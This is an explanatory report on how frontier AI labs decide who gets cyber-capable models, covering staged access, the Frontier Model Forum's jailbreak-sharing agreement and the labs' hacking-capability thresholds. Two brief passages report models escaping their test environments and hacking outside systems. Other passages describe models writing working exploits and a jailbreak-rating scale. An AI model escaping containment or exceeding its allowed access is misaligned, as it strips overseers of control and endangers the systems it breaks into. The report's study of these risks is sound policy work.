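# How frontier AI developers coordinate the release of cyber-capable models

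## What is at stake in releasing a cyber-capable AI model?

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can do substantial parts of the work of finding or exploiting software flaws, or of running an intrusion into a network, by itself or for a user. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models, can produce one without intending to. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A lab that keeps improving its models will therefore probably have to decide at some point who may use a system that can break into computers. Most of the people affected by that decision will never use the model, but they run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone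 else, so a flaw in one of those programs affects all their machines.

### One flaw, two uses

OpenBSD is an operating system known for tight security and often used to run firewalls. For 27 years, its networking code contained a flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found the flaw in early 2026. Researchers put the software in an isolated container, asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and repeated this about a thousand times. Carlini and colleagues report that the runs cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

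Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, meaning that the people who could fix it do not know about it, so no patch exists. An honest finder tells the maintainers, the programmers (many of them volunteers) who look after the software, and they write, test and release a patch for users to install. A dishonest finder writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and attacks while the maintainers still know nothing. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw and the maintainers patched it, but a criminal group with the same model and $20,000 to spend could have found it the same way.

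A lab cannot easily remove a model's ability to exploit software flaws while keeping its ability to patch them, which is known as the dual-use problem. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that make a model better at patching also make it better at exploiting. When they gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in Firefox, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

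Criminals have begun to use AI in this way too. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a gang that planned a mass attack with a zero-day in a popular administration tool. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the vendor before the attack got going, and a patch followed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google is confident that an AI model helped because the code had textbook-style comments and an invented severity score. It doubts the model was its own Gemini but does not name another, so it is unclear which kind of release the criminals took advantage of.

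It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the balance depends partly on choices about who gets access to models. The report adds that defenders are at a disadvantage because organizations such as hospitals and power companies hesitate to adopt AI tools without a standard way to check their quality, while attackers do not. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, which are programs that feed software random input until it crashes. But they concede that attackers could gain in the short term if labs release models carelessly.

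### From internal use to open weights

A lab can publish a model, withhold it, or give it a restricted release, making it available only to chosen users for a time or indefinitely. These options differ mainly in how far the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw the model once people are using it.

When a lab limits a model to internal use, only its own staff have access, and the lab can log every session, retrain the model or switch it off. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model for very long tasks in 2026, after staff use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company then restored limited access with new tests and closer monitoring. Internal use still carries risk. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, mentions incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic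 and Meta in which models escaped their test environments and hacked into outside systems.

Government testers usually get the model next. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before and after release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The developer can still change the model while testers have it. But Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI tests in classified environments, so the developer may see less of the testers' work than of a customer's.

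*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave a third agency a role in June 2026: the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence. The NSA's director decides which models have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

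A lab can then give selected partners access. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The partners use the model over the internet and never hold a copy, so the developer can add filters or close an account. But with this and every wider form of access, the developer cannot take back what users have already learned, such as a list of unpatched flaws, which remains dangerous after the account is closed.

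Vetted access is available to many more users, who must prove who they are and what they do before getting a model that refuses fewer security requests. The developer keeps its controls and has a name for each account. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, applicants show identity documents, most must let Anthropic retain their data, and the company can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

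In a general release anyone can sign up, and the developer relies on safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks) to stop or detect misuse. Some users will look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. The developer can block a jailbreak only once it knows about it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that this is hard to notice because a skilled attacker spreads a job over many sessions and accounts, each of which looks innocent. Starting with its Claude Fable 5 model, the company therefore kept data for 30 days and compared it across accounts. Banks and other regulated firms objected. For them, Anthropic is introducing an arrangement that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage and sends automatic warnings to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's staff see less. A developer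 also cannot recall the answers its model has given. A competitor may collect them in bulk and train its own model on them against the developer's terms, which is known as adversarial distillation.

The last option is to publish the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats this step as the critical threshold, because the developer can no longer monitor use, update a filter or revoke access, and a user can train the refusals out of a private copy. Releasing a safer version later does not change the copies people already have. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish weights. OpenAI occasionally does too, and released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 while keeping its strongest models closed.

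Most large labs have a frontier AI framework, a written policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it does when a model has them. The framework defines capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which the lab must test more or strengthen its safeguards. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) object in *The Oracle's Gambit* that such thresholds determine whether a lab may deploy a model but not the order in which people get it.

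### The case for giving defenders the model first

The order matters because an attacker has fewer steps to complete. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues model this as a game in which each side attempts one step a week and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. A step with success probability *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average, and each side's average total time is the sum of the averages for its steps.

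Mythos Preview has an estimated 0.31 chance per week of finding a flaw and 0.26 of building an exploit, so an attacker using it needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or seven weeks. A defender using the same model has a weekly chance of 0.31 of finding the flaw, 0.31 of writing the patch and 0.37 of testing it. With another week to ship the patch, the defender needs about ten weeks, and it takes nine more for every machine to have the patch. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker uses Opus 4.6, with weekly chances of 0.22 and 0.14, the attacker needs nearly twelve weeks, and the patch ships before the exploit is ready.

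In the full game, defenders benefit little when both sides get better models. As both move from the 2024 model GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent (from 0.27 to 0.34 on the game's scale) and the defender's losses hardly change. Withholding the new model from everyone gives the defender no lead either, since both sides keep the models they had. Giving the defender the new model first brings the attack rate back down to 0.27. The best head start is 24 weeks in the main calculation, which assumes two flaws, and about 12 weeks with a single flaw.

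The direction of the result is more reliable than the 24-week figure. The probabilities are guesses that five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, made from benchmark scores, and the cost to the lab of waiting is an assumption. When the researchers varied the probabilities within the range of the experts' disagreement, a head start was still the best option in 80 to 95 per cent of trials. But having the longer path does not by itself put the defender behind. With the estimates for GPT-4o, the calculation above gives about 35 weeks for the defender and 39 for the attacker.

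A head start also helps only if somebody can use it to ship patches. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because human reviewers were checking the serious reports before sending them on. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which models flaws as a queue waiting for repair, treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks and concludes that defenders must increase their capacity for both to stay ahead of attackers who use AI. A volunteer maintainer who receives a powerful scanner but no extra help mostly gets a longer list of flaws to fix. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap between discovery and patching by keeping hacking agents inside audited environments, releasing their abilities in stages, and turning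 what they find into suggested patches and tests that can be released safely.

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for the general strategy of shaping who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The strategy has three regimes, and the choice among them depends on how dangerous the model is and how well the defenders can handle it.

- Promote access suits lower-risk models. The developer offers them openly, and may pay or help important defenders to adopt them. It gives up most of its oversight in return for wide use.
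- Manage access suits the middle of the range. Users get different levels of ability according to their role and their own security, which takes a good deal of administration and can favour large firms over small ones.
- Deny by default is for the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a minor criminal group the powers of a state. Only a few defenders get in, under close monitoring.

Even the strictest regime gives some defenders access, because otherwise an attacker who steals a model or builds an equal one would face defenders who are unprepared. The drawback is that schools and water utilities, which attackers already favour as targets and which have little money for security, are unlikely to get access. They benefit mainly when a software company with access fixes a product they use.

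### When a rival has an equal model

Landolt and colleagues' game includes only one lab, and they leave competition between labs to later work. This is a large omission for a real lab, because maintainers' head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally capable model from any source. If one lab plans to give maintainers 24 weeks but a rival starts selling an equally capable model to the public after four, maintainers get only four weeks.

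A lab can hope to prevent uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person could do with the other tools available. Once an equally capable model is on sale with weak safeguards or free to download, a lab that withholds its own model removes very little uplift from attackers and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Caution before that point still gives software maintainers useful time to finish patches.

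The rival's model does not have to be quite equal, either. Johnson reports tests by the security company XBOW in which cheaper models, including Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, performed strongly on many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, models of that class had struggled with moderately complex jobs. The cheaper models cost so little that a user can run them repeatedly on a problem that a frontier model might solve in one attempt. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, so even a perfect agreement among the closed labs would be effective only for a limited time.

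This is why people call for labs to coordinate, which can mean four different things. Labs can share information, such as warnings about a new jailbreak, and each decide for itself what to do. They can share standards, so that a given test result means the same thing at every company, without promising anything about release dates. They can time releases together, for example by agreeing to give maintainers a fixed number of weeks with any model above a certain capability level before the public gets it. Or they can all agree not to release such a model until some condition is met.

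Labs can directly stop a rival from cutting the head start short only by agreeing on when to release their models or by jointly withholding them. These agreements are also the hardest to arrange, because each lab stands to gain by breaking them and because agreements between rivals on when to sell can raise competition law concerns. Sharing information and standards requires much less of a company, so evidence that labs warn each other about jailbreaks does little to show that they would hold back a product together.

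Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on severe AI risks through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. As of June 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not members.

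## What does the Frontier Model Forum do and not do?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Chris Meserole became its executive director that autumn, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. No company appears to have joined or left since. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to July 2026, includes no later announcement about members. When the Forum released a new framework in November 2026, it published statements of support from every member except Meta, but the omission is weak evidence that Meta has left. xAI is not a member, although, like Google and Microsoft, it lets CAISI test its models.

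A company that wants to join must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely used for at least twelve months. A developer of open-weight models that trails the leaders by less than a year could therefore meet the technical test. But applicants also need a record on safety. The Forum's *Membership* lists criteria that include published guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support for outside research, and at least three years of financial contributions. Each company must also give the Forum evidence of a safety review that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, but the company makes that decision itself.

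### Governance, money and lobbying

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under American tax law, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Meserole runs the Forum, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Four had titles in policy or global affairs, including Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help set priorities. The Forum's current summary of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board.

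The Forum's members also fund it through membership fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and more than half of its spending in both years went on programmes. This is enough for a small staff to run meetings and write reports, but it would cover little of the cost of testing every new model from six of the largest AI developers.

The law allows a 501(c)(6) to lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. It does answer official requests for comment, such as those on the American government's AI Action Plan in March 2025 and on the security of AI agents a year later. These answers could count as lobbying under a broad definition. When the Forum was founded, Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can be considered lobbying. He expected lawmakers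 to treat the Forum cautiously but to use it anyway, because they would need the industry's expertise. The Forum's policy does not stop its members from lobbying for themselves.

### The cyber workstream and the research grants

The Forum has four workstreams. One covers biology, one covers the safety frameworks that labs publish, and two cover computer security. The AI Security workstream is about protecting the labs' own models and the systems that hold them. AI-Cyber is about what a model could do to everyone else's computers, so it is the workstream closest to decisions about releasing cyber-capable models.

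According to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, the workstream aims to develop a shared understanding of how attackers might use AI, how to test models for cyber abilities and how to reduce the danger, as well as common approaches to capability thresholds. Experts from the member firms work with outside specialists, and they review all material before publication because a detailed paper on AI-assisted attacks could help an attacker. The workstream's main report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), notes that every member has published its own framework covering advanced cyber threats.

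The Forum's newest product is a scale for rating jailbreaks, and *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. An assessor scores a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The combined scores determine its tier. Without a common method, two labs may rate the same jailbreak differently, and a team may spend its time on a harmless jailbreak while a dangerous one goes unfixed.

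Anthropic had earlier published a draft with four very similar measures, which it worked on with its Project Glasswing partners. The draft uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's rating can change over time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that does so today gets the lowest rating, because every scanner already detects the flaw and an attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak.

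The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. If the scale works, it will give the labs a shared standard, which is one of the weaker kinds of coordination. The announcement sets no deadline for fixing a highly rated jailbreak and no rating at which a lab should withdraw a model.

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that began in late 2023. The money came from the four founding companies and from donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund at first, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025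 that it was closing.

Cybersecurity was among the subjects of the second round, but both projects that the annual report describes in detail are about biology. One is a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research. Safety teams and regulators can use it. The other is a set of about 1,000 prompts about dangerous bacteria. These projects suggest that the fund could also pay for cyber risk tests that no single lab owns.

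### How the information-sharing agreement works

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share safety information about frontier AI. The Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* also mentions early trials in which the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

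Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, and the information has to fit one of three categories.

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. A firm might share who is behind an attack, how they got in or technical traces that would help others recognise them.
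- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously.

In the agreement, "vulnerabilities" means flaws in the AI models themselves. The agreement gives Microsoft a way to warn Google about a jailbreak, but it gives neither company a way to report bugs in ordinary software, such as the one Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, to the volunteers who maintain it.

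A firm that receives information may use it only for the nine purposes listed in the Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026).

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Train a model to close a known safety gap, for example with synthetic data |
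| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures against a particular threat |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including exercises in which testers attack a model |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research on safety and on independent testing |
| Safety guidance development | Revise internal policies and procedures on safety and security |
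| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

If one member discovers a jailbreak that makes its model write working exploits, it may send the jailbreak to the other five through the Forum's confidential channel. A recipient can test the jailbreak on its own model, train the model to refuse and add a filter that catches similar attempts, but it cannot use the information to win customers from the sender.

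Sharing information about a capability of concern comes closer to a release decision. If a lab tells the others that its next model can find zero-days unaided, they can build better tests and look for the same ability in their own models. They can also revise their internal safety policies, and a revised policy could lead one of them to delay a launch. But each company would make that choice alone, and the nine uses do not include agreeing on a release date with a rival.

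The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Its public accounts mention these protections but not their terms, and its list of publications does not include the text of the agreement.

Only members take part. This leaves out xAI, smaller labs, the Chinese developers of open-weight models, governments, and the maintainers of software that a cyber-capable model might attack. It also leaves out independent researchers, who often discover jailbreaks before the labs do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that these researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report their findings to AI companies. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform on which outsiders report security flaws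 to companies. But reporting to one company is not enough when a jailbreak works on models from four.

### The first year of sharing

In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It credited the exchange with helping firms make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", which are requests that either a defender or an attacker might make, such as asking a model to scan a program for flaws. These materials help a lab decide which requests its model should answer and check whether the model answers them.

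The update gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how many jailbreaks the firms exchanged, how soon after discovery they shared them, or whether all six contributed. It also describes no case in which one company's warning led another to fix something. The May 2026 brief repeats that the sharing brought "concrete safety and security improvements" but adds no examples. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since criminals could use a list of working jailbreaks. But publishing a count, or describing a jailbreak that every member had already blocked, would reveal much less.

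The Forum plans to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier labs. In May it was still working on this and exploring what it could share with governments. Its list of publications, which runs to July 2026, does not show that the pilot has started or who is taking part. Including more labs would make the warnings more useful, because attackers can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak a working jailbreak.

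### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum argues in its May 2026 brief that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it, normally led by the company concerned.

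When a model escapes its test environment and hacks into an outside system, as has happened in past incidents, the lab's first job is to stop the model and help the organisation the model broke into. This is incident response. If the law defines the break-in as reportable, the lab must also notify the authority within the time allowed. Telling other labs how the model got out, so that they can check their own test environments, is information sharing. The Forum's agreement provides only for information sharing among members. The Forum does not receive official incident reports or direct a company's response.

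The brief also recommends that the law keep the three separate. If a company had to report a near miss to a regulator whenever it told a competitor about it, its lawyers would advise it not to tell anyone. The Forum therefore wants voluntary channels to handle less serious events and early warnings. It also wants precise definitions of reportable incidents, developed with input from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that leave time for analysis.

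The advice to limit mandatory reporting is reasonable, because a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one. But it also suits the Forum's members, who would have to report less. Each company decides what to share through a voluntary channel, and the public cannot find out what it left out. If an event falls below the legal definition, only six companies, or even just one, might ever know about it. The brief acknowledges that reporting serves oversight while sharing serves learning, so even a very good sharing system would not remove the need for oversight.

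### Meserole's testimony to Congress

On 4 June 2026 Meserole testified before a US House subcommittee that deals with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he argued that the cyber abilities of the newest models were impressive but "on trend" and should not have surprised anyone.

His main figures came from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in software projects. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. At the start of 2026, the leading models, Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored around 80 per cent. Mythos Preview then reached 93 per cent, which Meserole described as only slightly above the forecast.

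He also gave a short history of AI systems finding real flaws. In the summer of 2024, one system found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, during a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the spring of 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. That summer, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20.

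These figures support a narrower claim than the one he made. They show that progress was steady and visible well before Mythos Preview, and anyone who followed the field could have expected models to find serious flaws by 2026. But SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model repairs software, and differences look small near the top of its scale. The forecast implied a score of 87 per cent, or 13 failures in every hundred tasks, while Mythos Preview failed seven, about half as many. The counts of flaws come from different projects with different budgets, so they cannot show how steep the trend was.

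They also leave out exploitation. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6, which looks much more like a jump. A security team that had planned around the trend in finding flaws could have been unprepared for a model that wrote working exploits for so many of them.

Meserole said he was stressing the trend as a "wake-up call". He argued that policymakers had known too little about where capabilities were heading and would need to stay alert as progress continued. Their lack of knowledge also reflects on the Forum, which was founded to help companies share information with governments as well as with each other. By the time he spoke, the Forum had published reports and answered official requests for comment, but only the six companies were connected to the confidential channel through which a lab could describe an ability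 before announcing it.

He declined to advocate specific policy measures, in line with the policy on lobbying, but he set out priorities for Congress. He wanted it to strengthen existing channels, including the labs' voluntary arrangements with CAISI and the Forum's own agreement, because building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. He also wanted clear guidance on which security information, especially about adversarial distillation, companies can share under competition and export control law. He wanted companies that voluntarily give the government sensitive information to know when it might become public. The request for guidance suggests that the agreement's legal protections had not removed all doubt about what members could safely tell each other.

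Meserole also argued that one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks is to let defenders use advanced capabilities first. His examples were Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security workers access to the company's models. A single company runs each programme, chooses its users and decides when wider access begins. He did not ask for the Forum to help coordinate them.

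### No role in release decisions

The Forum's published documents give it no power to approve or delay a release and no role in setting the date. Members do not have to submit models to it for testing. Its membership criteria call for evidence of good practice, but they do not provide for audits after a company joins or penalties if it ignores its own framework. The Forum does not publish what its members have shared. No published Forum rule requires a member to tell the other five before it releases a model to the public, even one as capable as Mythos Preview.

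The Forum defends the narrow scope of its agreement on practical grounds. Companies share less when they fear that a disclosure will lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. A security engineer who sends a working jailbreak to a rival is admitting that her own company's product is vulnerable. She is more likely to get permission if the rival can use the information only to fix its own models. Precise categories also bring together the specialists who can act on a warning and spare them many irrelevant messages. Members would probably report fewer problems to a body that could punish them or hold back their products, and they would involve their lawyers more often.

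This plausibly explains why six competitors signed, and it fits the Forum's report of successful exchanges. But the same companies have never tried a broader agreement, so there is no way to tell how much sharing one would have discouraged. The argument also explains only why the people who exchange jailbreaks should not police each other. The companies could keep that exchange as it is and discuss releases elsewhere, as far as competition law allows.

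The case against relying on the Forum is that defenders need a head start, and a rival that sells an equally capable model early cuts it short, even if the two companies share information about jailbreaks. Better safeguards on the rival's model would stop some attackers from using it, but maintainers would still have less time to write and ship their patches.

Sharing information about capabilities could even make restraint harder. If a lab learns that a competitor is close to matching its model, it also learns that holding the model back will achieve less than it had hoped. The agreement does not permit the lab to use the warning for commercial planning, but the people who decide on a launch would still know about it. No published evidence shows that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason for labs to seek some understanding about release timing when they share news of dangerous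 capabilities.

For now, the decision to release a model depends on each company's own framework and on whoever has the authority to apply it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority for decisions. Four of those five companies belong to the Forum, so membership does not guarantee that outsiders can tell who would stop a dangerous release.

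### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check who the members are, what the Forum has published and what Meserole told Congress. As a tax-exempt organisation, the Forum must also file a public annual return. Researchers can compare the members' frameworks, and they can apply the new jailbreak scale to known cases to see whether independent assessors agree.

The sharing itself is much harder to examine. If two labs block the same jailbreak in the same week, one may have warned the other, or both may have read about it online. If a jailbreak keeps working on one member's model for months, perhaps nobody shared it, or the company was warned and did nothing. An auditor with access to the Forum's records could tell these cases apart and publish totals without revealing any technique. The Forum has not announced such an audit.

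Three of the Forum's founders may be planning a separate body with a stronger role. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the companies hope to launch one by early 2027. They would model it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. As of late September 2026, the plan did not specify what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

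## Do the labs agree on when a model is dangerous at hacking?

Each lab decides on releases under its own frontier AI framework, so two labs with equally capable models will act alike only if their frameworks set similar thresholds. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum mostly agree on which abilities to worry about, but they agree much less on how strong an ability must be to count as dangerous. Outsiders often cannot compare the labs' test results.

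### Two shared thresholds

In its February 2026 report on advanced cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum identified two thresholds that recur in its members' frameworks. A model crosses the first when it greatly helps people with little security training carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when it can carry out an entire attack without a human.

The first threshold concerns how many people can attack, and the second concerns how many attacks can run at once. A human intruder gets tired and can work on only a few targets, while copies of a model can work on hundreds day and night. A model can cross one threshold without crossing the other. A model that teaches well might turn a beginner into a competent intruder without being able to run an intrusion itself, and a model that can run intrusions only after an expert has set up its tools would do little for a beginner.

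Several members decide what to test by listing the steps of an attack and asking which ones usually slow attackers down. The Forum suggests checking whether a model does any of five things much better than the other resources an attacker could use: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a network, and autonomously attacking a well-protected target. Nearly every member treats finding zero-days as a major step up, since a model that can exploit only known flaws is much less useful against anyone who has installed the patches.

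Most of the thresholds are about help to unskilled attackers. Few cover help to a state's hacking units, which need less of it but could do more damage with it. The Forum also leaves open how to count small amounts of help to many people. A model that makes ten thousand beginners slightly better might do more harm than one that helps a single gang a lot, but a test that measures help to one user at a time would miss this.

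Labs could base their danger thresholds on computing power, expected harm or capabilities. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Expected harm is a much better guide but very hard to estimate. Most members use capabilities, which fall somewhere in between on both counts. Meta describes outcomes, such as the takeover of a company's network, and assesses whether its model could bring them about.

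### The six companies' wording

The Forum's report includes a table of its members' thresholds as of January 2026. The version below adds later changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. "Hardened" systems are set up to resist attack, for example by installing every patch and switching off features that an intruder could use.

| Company | A model crosses the threshold when | Date of the wording |
|---|---|---|
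| Amazon | it gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | it can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect | May 2025. The main table of the July 2026 policy has no cyber threshold |
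| Google DeepMind | it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | January 2026 |
| Meta | it can take over a company-sized network that follows best practice; or find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them; or cause widespread economic damage through scams | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | High: it gives people of low to medium skill "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: it gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major flaws, or gives well-funded experts new strategies that work on hardened targets | January 2026 |
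| OpenAI | High: it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Critical: without human help, it develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | April 2025. The Critical wording was still in use in September 2026 |

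Some of the January wording may be out of date, since the Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind and Meta, among other labs, with new or updated frameworks in the summer of 2026.

The entry for Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview, was soon out of date. The Forum published its report on 13 February 2026, and Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the company replaced its whole policy eleven days later. Anthropic's main policy, the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but it no longer names a level of hacking ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic does assess offensive cyber risks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law.

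OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. It defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people. But OpenAI (2026) still describes its older Preparedness Framework, the source of the High and Critical levels, as the foundation of its approach.

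Labs can use the same name for different levels. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called High, but Microsoft's depends on how much a model helps a person, while OpenAI's depends on how much of the work the model automates. If one company told the other that its new model was High, the other company would still have to ask what the model could do.

### How labs test for hacking ability

Labs use five main kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to break into a program or server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These tasks are easy to grade, and scores have risen fast. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). But each task tests a single skill, and the model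 is told there is a flag to find, whereas a real intruder may not know where a system's weakness is or whether it has one.

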